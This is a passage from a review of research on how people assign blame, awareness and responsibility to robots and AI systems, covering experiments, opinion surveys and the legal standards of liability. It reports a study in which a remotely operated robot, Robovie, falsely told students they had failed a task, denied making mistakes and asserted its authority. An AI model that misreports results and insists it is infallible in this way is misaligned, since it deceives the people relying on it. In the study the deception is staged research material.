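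Earlier research by the same team had found that people blame a human more for diverting the train and a robot more for leaving it alone. The first experiment, with 633 participants, found this difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot, as long as the wording did not dwell on the victim. On a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible", blame for the mechanical robot averaged 24.0 if it diverted the train and 31.4 if it did not, while the repairman's averages were 47.9 and 27.8. People judged the humanoid robot much like the repairman, blaming it about 10 points more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the mechanical drawing makes people think of an unemotional calculator that feels no guilt, which they expect to sacrifice one life for four.

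The evidence for this is weak. Only the comparison between the two robots isolates appearance, and it was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the reversal, and participants blamed every agent more for acting than for doing nothing. In a third, with 423 people and a slightly different story, participants blamed the mechanical robot a little more for doing nothing than for acting (38.7 compared with 33.6), but the contrast with the human just missed significance (p = 0.08).

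There is even less reason to think that the drawings worked by changing how much of a mind people saw in the machines. In the third experiment, participants held the same beliefs about what robots in general can think and feel, whichever drawing they had seen. The stationary AI system had no face or limbs, yet people blamed it in the same pattern as the humanoid robot. Participants also rated the two robots about equally intelligent and trustworthy, so the human shape did not make the robot look cleverer.

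In each experiment, between 23% and 36% of participants wrote that a machine was not a proper target of blame, and many of them set the slider to zero. A zero for blame, like a zero for awareness, can therefore be a refusal to answer the question.

### A tool that gets the credit

People can hold an AI system responsible even when nothing about it seems human. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The car has an AI assistant that warns the driver by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or avoids the crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

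Participants mostly described the assistant as a tool. But after a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was on than when it was off, and the driver 28 points less responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, although a voice is a standard way to make a machine seem human.

Even when the assistant was on, people on average did not agree that it was responsible for the crash. They only disagreed less strongly than when it was off. The published differences imply that its average rating when on was at most 4, and probably well below zero. People gave it much more credit when the driver avoided the crash, rating it 86 points higher, about level with the driver. Longin and colleagues compare this with the inverse outcome effect in the fertiliser experiment, but a simpler explanation may be that people can see the warning worked when the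 driver avoids a crash, and blame the driver when a crash follows a warning.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the car had an ordinary warning device without AI, and people did not hold the device more responsible for a crash when it was turned on. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share out the responsibility because AI is involved. People were not randomly assigned to read about AI or the ordinary device, because the two studies were separate, but both groups came from the same website and were similar in age and education.

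The effect on the driver is less clear, because the driver's responsibility also fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on, though this drop was not significant in the main analysis. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having any warning system at all.

Participants did not rate the assistant's mind. Some may have taken "AI" to mean something that understands the road, and others just a cleverer device that should have done better.

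### Clumsy or careless?

A robot's behaviour can suggest a mind more directly than a label can. In a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), *When robots appear to have a mind*, 63 people from a university watched seven short videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at a task. For half of them, the robot seemed unable to do the task. For example, it dropped a toy giraffe before reaching the box where the toy belonged. For the rest, it seemed not to be trying, and it gripped the giraffe properly and then threw it away. The researchers based this contrast on Weiner's theory, according to which people sympathise with a student who fails a test despite working hard but are annoyed with one who fails after going out partying.

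Participants who saw the careless robot rated its agency higher (2.80, compared with 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5) and blamed it more (2.04, compared with 1.55). They were slightly more disappointed in it, but no angrier with it and no keener to sell it or put it away. Even the careless robot's blame rating was near the bottom of the scale.

Blame correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82). Once the analysis controlled for agency, the videos people had seen made no further difference to blame, as would be expected if the videos affected blame by making the robot seem to have more of a mind. However, the effect also disappeared when the analysis controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, and the careless robot was much less predictable. The two explanations are compatible since, according to the three-factor theory, people see more of a mind in unpredictable things.

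A more serious problem is that the careless robot had shown it could pick up a giraffe. In the path model of blame, being able to do better is itself a reason for blame, whatever the robot had in mind. The agency questions covered the robot's control over the situation, so they partly measured this ability too.

### Arguing with a robot

The participants in these studies had nothing at stake, but Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had a robot deny people a $20 prize. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that talked about bonsai trees and complimented them on their shoes. An experimenter secretly controlled it, as Ackerman explains in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. Robovie then offered each student $20 for finding seven items in two minutes. The researchers had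 made the task easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five.

When students objected, Robovie told them it never made mistakes like that. The *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) shows that the script had the robot claim responsibility for the score and assert its authority. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

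In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would a person and more than they would a vending machine. About three-quarters believed it could think and half called it conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. These answers suggest much more belief in a machine's mind than Lima and colleagues found with written stories, although the questions were different. Because there were only 40 students, the true figure for accountability among similar people could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

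Every student met the same talkative robot, and no comparison group was denied the prize by a silent scoring machine, so the experiment cannot show that Robovie's conversation made people hold it accountable. They might have been just as indignant at a broken ticket gate that kept their money. The hidden operator also made Robovie converse better than any robot could have on its own in 2012. The encounter was unrealistic then, but is much less so now that language models can chat fluently.

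Meeting a robot in person does not always lead people to blame it. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) compared an emotional robot with an unemotional one, both of which admitted to doing wrong. Some people who saw the robot in an online video were willing to punish it, but those who met it in a laboratory wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. The confession may explain why this result differs from the one for Robovie, since it is hard to stay angry with a robot that admits fault.

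### When either player could be at fault

Robovie was plainly mistaken, but after many real failures it is unclear whether the person or the machine caused them. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, created this uncertainty with a game for money. Forty-eight Japanese adults in their twenties played ten rounds against each of three partners: a woman they took for another participant, a small robot that greeted them, and a computer. In each round, both players chose to ask for more or to give way:

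| | Partner asks for more | Partner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant asks for more** | Both lose 10 yen | Participant gets 100 yen, partner 20 |
| **Participant gives way** | Participant gets 20 yen, partner 100 | Neither gets anything |

The researchers told participants, falsely, that people earned 500 yen on average. All three partners asked for more six times out of ten, in random order, and every participant earned less than 500 yen. Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the shortfall, and how responsible each was for it.

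Participants held the three partners about equally responsible (3.42 for the human, 3.02 for the robot and 3.10 for the computer, on a scale from 1 to 7). But when they divided responsibility between themselves and the robot, those who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible (a correlation of −0.43), and those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (0.34). Participants who came to see less agency in the human partner during the game tended to see her as the cause (−0.36). None of the correlations for the computer was significant.

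The result for agency is the opposite of what was found by Joo and by van der Woerdt and Haselager. Kawai and colleagues explain that agency here means intelligence, and people who think their partner is intelligent tend to conclude that the mistake was their own. If that is right, people blame a capable machine more when it has clearly done something wrong, but less when nobody knows who was at fault.

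Kawai and colleagues fitted a separate model to each partner and concluded that people reason differently about robots and computers. The difference may be smaller than it appears from the separate models. Perceived experience correlated with responsibility at 0.34 for the robot and 0.28 for the computer. Only the first correlation was significant, but a group of 48 people is too small to tell them apart. The experiment also controlled only which partner people faced, not how much of a mind they saw in it, so anger at the robot could have raised the experience ratings.

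### Mind, skill or independence?

Joo's two experiments and the giraffe study each made a machine seem to have more of a mind and measured both perceived mind and blame. The table shows how much each measure changed, in standard deviations, so the experiments can be roughly compared.

| Humanlike version | Increase in perceived mind (standard deviations) | Increase in blame (standard deviations) | What else may have changed |
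|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a name and hobbies, including Tay (Joo) | 0.55 | 0.37 | How much the AI stood out as a character |
| Tony (Joo) | 0.75 | 0.35 | Perceived autonomy |
| Careless robot (van der Woerdt and Haselager) | 0.94 (agency only) | 0.60 | Proven skill and predictability |

Blame rose in all three, by roughly half to two-thirds as much as perceived mind did. Joo herself raised the first rival explanation, that readers may have blamed Tay because no programmer or manager appeared in its story. So she gave the programmer, the company and a management team explicit roles in Tony's story, and the difference in blame was about the same size.

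Perceived skill is harder to deal with because it could exaggerate the effect of perceived mind or hide it. If a friendly face makes a robot seem more competent, people might blame it more for an obvious failure, as with the giraffe, and less for an ambiguous one, as in the money game. If the effects of perceived skill and perceived mind cancelled out in an experiment, perceived mind would wrongly appear not to matter.

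Researchers could reduce the problem by telling all participants the same facts about the robot's success rate and who supervises it, then changing only its face or manner. Malle and Scheutz came closest to this. They used identical text and two robots that seemed equally intelligent, and their effect was the least reliable. A single drawing is a weak way to suggest a mind, so their result is not strong evidence against the theory. But it gives some reason to suspect that part of the effect in the other experiments came from what the machine could do or how freely it seemed to act.

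### Chatbots that talk about themselves

A chatbot's words alone can make it seem to have a mind. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of the text create this impression, using 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model. Three researchers scored every passage for eight features, such as fluency, empathy and logical reasoning. Then 123 South Koreans, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one.

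The researchers analysed each participant's ratings separately, and the features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. The AI most often seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking (significant for 39 people) or expressed its own emotions (significant for 35). Displays of knowledge also had a significant effect for 39 people, usually making the AI seem less conscious. Showing that it understood the user's feelings made no clear difference. Fluent writing made the AI seem more conscious to one group of participants and less conscious to another.

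Displays of knowledge may have lowered the ratings because a chatbot full of facts reminds people of an encyclopedia. If so, an AI agent that explained exactly what its mistake had done could convince people that it knew the facts but seem less conscious to them.

Kang and colleagues scored the features of existing passages and did not change them, so something else about the passages could explain the ratings. A chatbot is most likely to describe its feelings when someone has asked what it is like to be an AI, and that topic may make people think about consciousness. A controlled test would take one answer to one question and add or remove a sentence such as "I notice that I am unsure about this". Kang's participants also did not judge any wrongdoing. Joo's results suggest that people would blame a chatbot slightly more for dangerous advice if it talked about its feelings, but Joo's AI systems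 had human biographies and did not converse with anyone.

In the Korean study, people who used chatbots more often thought AI consciousness more likely (a correlation of 0.31). Using chatbots may make people more inclined to think AI could be conscious, or people who already see a mind in chatbots may enjoy talking to them more. Comșa describes a proposal by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan to "engineer an encounter" with an unfamiliar AI system. People would interact with the system in a shared world, and researchers would see whether those people started to talk about it as conscious.

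In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) asked people at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion created with the app Replika. Beforehand, some participants read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", while others read that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The first description made people somewhat more open to feeling in step with Jackie, but no more inclined to think that Jackie could inspire or fulfil them.

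The conversation did not make people more convinced that a chatbot has feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience before the conversation, and rated Jackie at 3.92 and 2.29 afterwards. The comparison is rough, because a person can think Jackie is less capable than other AI systems. But the result was similar in the money game, where people rated the same partner twice. Playing ten rounds against the robot or the computer made no significant difference to how much of a mind they saw in it.

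The average ratings in the Jackie study were stable, but some participants' ratings may have risen while others' fell. The standard deviation of the agency ratings was 1.06 before the chat and 1.53 after it, so participants disagreed more about Jackie than they had about AI in general. During the chat, many had asked Jackie directly whether it had a mind or considered itself alive, and the same answers may have impressed some people and put others off.

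## What surveys find about belief in machine minds

Only about one in six US adults thinks some existing AI system is sentient. This share has hardly changed since before ChatGPT, from 18% in 2021 to 17% in November 2026, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Respondents had no accident or offence to judge, so their answers show what people believe about machines when nothing has gone wrong.

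The institute, a US non-profit research organisation, has run five national surveys, each with a new sample: 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. With samples of this size, the true change since 2021 could be anywhere from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two.

In an additional survey reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 adults whether any robots or AIs that currently exist are sentient. People could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". They defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", and defined "robots/AIs" very broadly, even including virtual copies of human brains.

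Many of those who answered "yes" were apparently not thinking of chatbots. In a 2023 survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 20% of people said that some existing AI was sentient, but only 10% said so about ChatGPT. The others may have had in mind a humanoid robot, or something they suspect a laboratory is hiding. This might also explain why 18% already answered "yes" in 2021, when hardly anybody had talked to a modern chatbot.

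Beliefs about AI's feelings were less stable. More people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 this had fallen back to the 2021 level. This is compatible with the steadier answers about sentience because the questions about feelings asked how much AI has them, so someone can move from "not at all" to "a little" and back while always answering "no" to the sentience question.

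People also became less willing to protect sentient AI if it were to exist. The share who agreed it would deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, while worry about harm from AI grew. In the 2023 data, people who felt more threatened by AI tended to see less of a mind in language models. Pauketat and colleagues note that fear might make people less willing to see a mind in AI, or that seeing a mind in it might make them less afraid.

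### How 17% and 67% can both be right

A survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) seems to contradict these results. In July 2023, they asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and 67% thought there was at least some possibility that it had conscious experience. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a higher figure, 74%, among 1,736 people in Poland.

Both surveys used a scale from 1 to 100. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) report that 1 meant ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant it "clearly has" them. The 67% includes everyone who chose 2 or more. Because the lowest number was labelled "clearly does not", a person who thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious has a good reason to choose a higher one.

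The table shows how people with different opinions might answer the two kinds of question.

| What the person thinks | "Is any existing AI sentient?" | Rating of ChatGPT (1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| It is obvious that no AI has experiences | No | 1 |
| AI almost certainly has none, but who knows | No | 2 to 10 |
| There is no way to tell | Not sure | Perhaps 50 |
| ChatGPT probably has some | Yes | 51 to 100 |

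Only the people in the last row count towards the 17%, but those in the last three rows all count towards the 67%.

The published averages suggest that many people hold the views in the middle rows. In another survey of 410 US adults in summer 2024, Colombatto and colleagues found that 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was 6 and the mean 21.5. Together with the spread of the answers, these figures imply that between 4% and 35% of participants chose a number in the upper half of the scale. The 17% from the national surveys is well within that range.

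The mean was higher in 2023, at 25.6. It fell almost entirely because the share of people who chose the lowest number rose from 33% to 43%. Everyone else gave an average of about 38 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the mean fell because the two samples contained different kinds of people.

Some news coverage left out these distinctions. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opens with the claim that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto herself described AI consciousness as "already a reality" for most of the public. But even among participants who chose a number above 1, the average rating was well below the middle of the scale.

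The Polish figure has the same limitation, because a rating of 2 counts as much as a rating of 100. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* describes it as close to the US result. That is fair for the 67% found in 2023 but less so for the 57% found a year later.

### Who answers, and what they may answer

Survey results depend heavily on whether people can answer "not sure". In late 2024, 17% of the Sentience Institute's national sample said that sentient AI exists, 45% said it does not, and 38% were not sure. The 55% who did not rule it out were close to the 57% who gave ChatGPT more than the lowest rating that summer.

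The close match is partly luck, because the two samples were recruited differently. Colombatto and colleagues recruited through the website Prolific, as Lima and colleagues did for their smaller sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questionnaire to the national sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific. Of the Prolific participants, only 11% said that sentient AI exists, 64% said that it does not, and 25% were not sure.

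Only 36% of people on Prolific left open the possibility that some AI is sentient, but 57% of Colombatto and colleagues' participants chose a number above 1 for ChatGPT. The first question covered any AI, not just ChatGPT, which should have produced more belief. But it asked about happiness and suffering, which are only some of the things a being might experience, and that should have produced less. The graded scale probably accounts for some of the difference, because it let people report small doubts that they would otherwise have rounded down to "no".

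The Prolific sample matched the US population in age and sex, but its members were better educated, more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI. Adjusting for differences like these did not make the two samples' attitudes to AI match. Psychologists often recruit from Prolific or similar websites, so this problem also affects much of the research on blame. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups can still be valid in an unusual sample, but percentages from it may not describe the whole country.

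### The public and AI researchers

Researchers have also asked people for a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the results and defines subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions such as sights and sounds, and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

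| Probability that AI with subjective experience exists | Public (median) | AI researchers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The public thought it slightly more likely than researchers did that such a system already existed, but also more likely that none ever would. The typical researcher thought the chance was negligible, but a minority in each group gave high probabilities. This raised the 2024 averages well above the medians, to 16% for the public and 12% for researchers.

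Some respondents answered a different version of the question, in which they named the year by which they thought such a system would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely to exist. The public's median year for 90% was 2075. But the median member of the public also saw a 25% chance that such a system would never exist, which is inconsistent with naming any year by which it will be 90% likely. This version did not let people answer "never", so some presumably picked a year because they had to. Dreksler and colleagues consider its forecasts less reliable for this reason.

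Wording also matters for questions about policy. In the same survey, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. A few months later, 66% of the Sentience Institute's national sample supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. That figure excludes people with no opinion, but this cannot explain the whole difference. Even if everyone in the first survey who neither agreed nor disagreed had supported a ban, support would have reached only 59%. "Sentience" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience", or a global ban may seem more worthwhile than a national one.

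Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, while most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks listed. As AI takes on more of this work, people who see a machine do a therapist's job well could decide that it must have experiences, or that it is not really doing the job.

Strong majorities of both groups agreed that an AI system should be accountable for its actions if they were confident it had subjective experience. The researchers did not ask the same question about AI without subjective experience, but Lima and colleagues' results suggest that many people would hold that kind of AI at least partly accountable too.

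### As unfeeling as a rock, as responsible as a chimpanzee

An AI system's rating of 20 out of 100 is easier to interpret when the same people have also rated a rock and a cat. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US participants from Prolific to judge a random half of 26 entities, made up of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each entity came with a picture and a two-sentence description.

Participants answered two questions about each entity's agency (whether it can plan and work towards goals, and whether it can exercise self-control) and two about its experience (whether it can feel pain, and whether it can feel pleasure). They also answered two about its responsibility (how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome). The table gives the average for each pair of questions, on a scale from 0 to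 100.

| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest-rated entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy (39.4) | Rock (4.0) | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | Plate (3.6) | 96.9 |
| Responsibility | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | Plate (9.3) | 94.3 |

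ChatGPT's ratings for experience did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive. Jennie, a robot built to look and move like a real puppy, was rated far below an ant.

Participants rated the agency of all the AI systems above that of the inanimate objects and below that of the ant. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a toddler's. Participants seem to have rated the toddler below the ant too, perhaps because one of the two questions was about self-control, which toddlers have little of. A low agency score therefore does not mean that people think a machine is less intelligent than an insect.

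Responsibility scores were higher and more varied. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee. This resembles the pattern in the studies of offences, where people saw little awareness in machines but assigned them a good deal of responsibility, although participants here were given no story about wrongdoing.

Participants who saw more agency or experience in an AI system held it more responsible, but these perceptions together accounted for only 11% of the variation in responsibility scores. Participants rated Cicero highest in agency of all the AI systems, yet its responsibility score was among the lowest. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people consider what harm a system could do. Cicero plays a board game in which it can betray allies, so it can do much less harm than a car, which could kill someone.

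The comparison with a chimpanzee needs care. Half of the responsibility score came from the question about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Someone could think it very wrong for a car to run a person over without blaming the car, just as Maninger and Shank's participants judged machines' acts wrong without blaming the machines very much. Some participants may also have been thinking of Tesla, the company. Ladak and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that this was unlikely to explain their results, but they accept that two questions cannot fully separate judgments of a machine from judgments of its makers.

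### Who sees more of a mind in AI?

In the 2023 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, more frequent users of ChatGPT thought it more likely to be conscious, as did frequent chatbot users in the South Korean study of conversations with Claude. Average ratings hardly changed when people talked to a companion chatbot or played against a robot, so conversation itself may not explain the pattern.

The larger survey in 2024 suggests a different explanation. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as Replika, which people use for company. Only the use of social AI predicted how conscious people thought ChatGPT was. Each step up the eight-step scale, from "never" to "more than once a day", went with a rating 4.5 points higher out of 100. If the relationship is linear, daily users of social AI apps would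 rate ChatGPT about 30 points higher than people who had never tried one.

Talking to a companion chatbot may convince people that chatbots have feelings, and they may then extend this belief to ChatGPT. But people who already believe chatbots have feelings have more reason to download a companion, and lonely people may be more likely both to hold this belief and to download one, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism would predict.

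National trends make it doubtful that ordinary use of AI has much effect on belief in machine minds. AI use grew enormously between 2023 and 2026, but the share of Americans who think some AI is sentient did not rise, and fewer people attributed feelings to AI. In the Prolific sample, 64% of people had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, but fewer of them believed in sentient AI. Within the samples, though, people with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more of a mind to it, so something other than exposure must explain the lower belief in the Prolific sample.

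In Poland, older people and those with more education were slightly more sceptical that ChatGPT is conscious, while people on the political right were slightly less sceptical. In the 2023 US survey, age, gender, politics, religion and exposure to AI were among the most consistent predictors of attitudes to AI.

### Does a machine that feels seem more trustworthy?

People who think ChatGPT is conscious say they trust it more, but they do not follow its advice more often. Colombatto and colleagues found this by giving 410 participants a questionnaire and a 40-question quiz. Each quiz question named two countries and asked which had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

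When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to switch (a correlation of −0.10). The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if belief in ChatGPT's consciousness made people more willing to take its advice.

Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. People who rated its intelligence higher followed its advice more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher followed it somewhat less often. Higher ratings on either set tended to accompany higher ratings of consciousness, so the two tendencies may have roughly cancelled out in the overall result.

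The researchers suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased, which is unhelpful for factual questions such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany. The result could be different for advice about a divorce, where many people would want an adviser who knows how it feels to be hurt. The researchers did not vary how much feeling ChatGPT seemed to have, so the link might also reflect some other difference between the participants.

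People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did, however, say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Some of that correlation could come from people who choose high numbers on every scale, a habit that would not affect whether they changed their answers in the quiz. Taking ChatGPT's advice did not significantly improve participants' scores. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were before they saw it.

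### Able to feel, or aware of an act?

All of these questions are about what a machine can experience or do in general, so they don't measure whether people think it is aware of what it is doing on a particular occasion. If Suzy locks her front door while lost in thought, she is a conscious being but may not be aware of turning the key. Similarly, someone who believes that ChatGPT has feelings could still doubt that it knew it was giving dangerous advice.

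A person can think a machine knew what it was doing without thinking it can feel. The 83% who answered "no" or "not sure" about sentient AI could therefore still consider a machine aware of its actions, as could the 17% who believe in sentient AI.

In an additional survey in 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked people to what extent language models have 14 capacities, including "situational awareness" and "self-awareness". Factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer similarly, produced three groups: thinking and getting on with people, having goals of one's own, and feeling.

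Situational awareness belonged mainly with thinking and getting on with people (a loading of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) and had almost nothing to do with feeling (0.02). Self-awareness was spread across all three groups (0.39, 0.38 and 0.25). People therefore seem to treat awareness of a situation as a kind of competence, much like being rational. This is some evidence that they could call a machine aware without believing it can feel. But "situational awareness" is a stock phrase from aviation and the military, and people might answer differently if asked whether a machine was aware of hurting somebody.

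The results of the 2024 survey are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for capacities related to intelligence, including "knowing", and 12 for those related to experience. In Lima and colleagues' study, awareness ratings for machines that had committed an offence averaged 18% of the way up the scale, much closer to ChatGPT's ratings for experience. Perhaps people judging an offence think of awareness as something felt. Or they may have had less capable machines in mind, since that study came before ChatGPT.

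Researchers could close this gap with a survey about a particular event. Respondents could read a wrong answer that a chatbot really gave, then say whether the chatbot knew at the time that the answer was wrong, whether it could foresee what the user would do next, and whether it can feel anything. Asking the same people all three questions would show how many consider a machine aware but unfeeling.

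### Belief, guess or habit of speech?

Two people who give the same rating may not share a belief. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that a statement such as "ChatGPT is conscious" might express. At one end is pretence, as when a company markets its chatbot as caring while noting elsewhere that it is not sentient. At the other end are delusions that no evidence can shift. Several of the attitudes in between could affect a survey:

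- Conformity: people give the answer they think the researchers expect, perhaps because the media so often describe chatbots in psychological terms.
- Allegiance: they want to show support for a group, such as technology enthusiasts or fans of a companion app.
- Imagination: they treat a chatbot as conscious because this makes talking to it more enjoyable, as they might with a cartoon character.
- Acceptance: they think it safer to treat a chatbot as conscious in case it is, without judging that it is.
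- In-between belief: they sincerely say that it is conscious, but their other reactions do not fit.
- Belief: they think it is true, and may or may not be open to changing their minds.

Guesses are probably also common. In the national sample, 38% said they were not sure whether sentient AI exists when they had that option. The scale from 1 to 100 has no such option, so people with no opinion have to pick a number. Since 1 is the lowest answer, every guess or careless click above it adds to the share who attribute "some" consciousness to ChatGPT. In the 2024 survey, at least roughly 7% of participants chose a number from 2 to 6, and those answers may not reflect any real opinion.

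Careless answers are unlikely to explain all of the 17% who say that some AI is sentient. A person who picks one of three answers at random says "yes" a third of the time, so about half the sample would have had to answer at random to produce that figure. The ratings of ChatGPT are not random either, since people who thought it more conscious also thought it more capable of happiness, fear and other feelings, as we would expect if they understood the question.

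Habits of speech are more likely to affect answers about intelligence than answers about feelings. ChatGPT's average of 59 included ratings for "memory" and "communication", and people say a phone has memory without thinking it has a mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that the intentional stance is useful with chatbots, because treating ChatGPT as a helpful and honest assistant is a good way to predict what it will say. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found people regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

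Surveys that define their terms, such as those by Dreksler and colleagues and the Sentience Institute, leave less room for figurative answers. It is hard to say figuratively that an AI system has the capacity for happiness and suffering, though a respondent may skip the definition.

Peters notes that studies of belief in AI consciousness have so far relied entirely on self-reports. The quiz about countries recorded behaviour, but it could not test whether people meant what they said about consciousness, because an adviser can be conscious without knowing any geography. Feeling guilty after insulting a chatbot would be better evidence of sincere belief. Researchers could also use an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link chatbots with words such as "aware" or "unaware", or explain to people how language models produce answers and then ask again. People who sincerely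 believed that ChatGPT was conscious might change their ratings after the explanation, while those who were only playing along would have no belief to revise.

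## What jurors and the law do with blame for a machine

However much people blame a machine, nobody can sue it, fine it or put it on trial, because robots and AI programs are not legal persons. If a delivery robot knocks a pedestrian over, her lawyers have to find a person or a company to hold liable. What that person or company must have known to be liable depends on the kind of case.

### From purpose to strict liability

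The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped criminal law in many US states, ranks four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which is more common in civil law, requires none of them. The table applies all five standards to a company that builds and operates delivery robots.

| Standard | What the other side must show | Example | Must somebody have been aware? |
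|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Somebody wanted the harm | An engineer programs the robot to ram a neighbour | Yes |
| Knowledge | Somebody was practically certain that harm would follow | A manager knows the robot cannot detect wheelchairs and sends it through a crowd of wheelchair users | Yes |
| Recklessness | Somebody consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Tests show that the robot sometimes misses people in heavy rain, and a manager sends it out in a storm | Yes, of the risk |
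| Negligence | A reasonable person would have noticed the risk and acted on it | Nobody tested the robot in rain, though a careful company would have | No |
| Strict liability | A defective product caused the harm | The company tested everything, but this robot left the factory with a faulty brake | No |

In every row, the awareness that matters is a human's. If the robot was unaware of the pedestrian, it had no purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and a charge that it meant to hurt her fails. But the robot's unawareness is no defense for the manager who sent it out in a storm. If nobody at the company was aware of the risk, the company can still be liable for negligence or for a defective product.

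A robot that predicted the collision would be no easier to prosecute. But a log recording that its software had detected the woman two seconds earlier would help her lawyers show that the company could have prevented the accident.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat a company that deliberately avoids knowledge as if it had that knowledge. Courts have also convicted corporations by combining what several employees knew, though Gervais and Nay do not propose adding what the machine "knew" to that total. They argue that as evidence accumulates about how AI agents behave, companies deploying them will find it harder to say they were unaware of the risk. Conduct that would have been negligent a few years ago could then be reckless.

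Civil courts use "intent" more broadly than people do in conversation. In US tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and loss, a person who knows with substantial certainty that an act will cause harm can count as intending that harm. By that standard, a dentist who knows a procedure will hurt intends the pain, though the patient's consent rules out a claim.

### Mock jurors divide the fault

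A real verdict form does not list the AI system, so it cannot show how much fault jurors would have given it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had 199 mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI system listed and then without it.

Participants first learned the three conditions for legally relevant fault: the act showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm was unlikely without the act, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The instructions added that foreseeability depends on what reasonable observers could foresee, regardless of what the parties knew. A participant could therefore find an AI system at fault without considering whether it was aware of anything.

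Each participant judged two of four stories, all involving a loss of $100,000:

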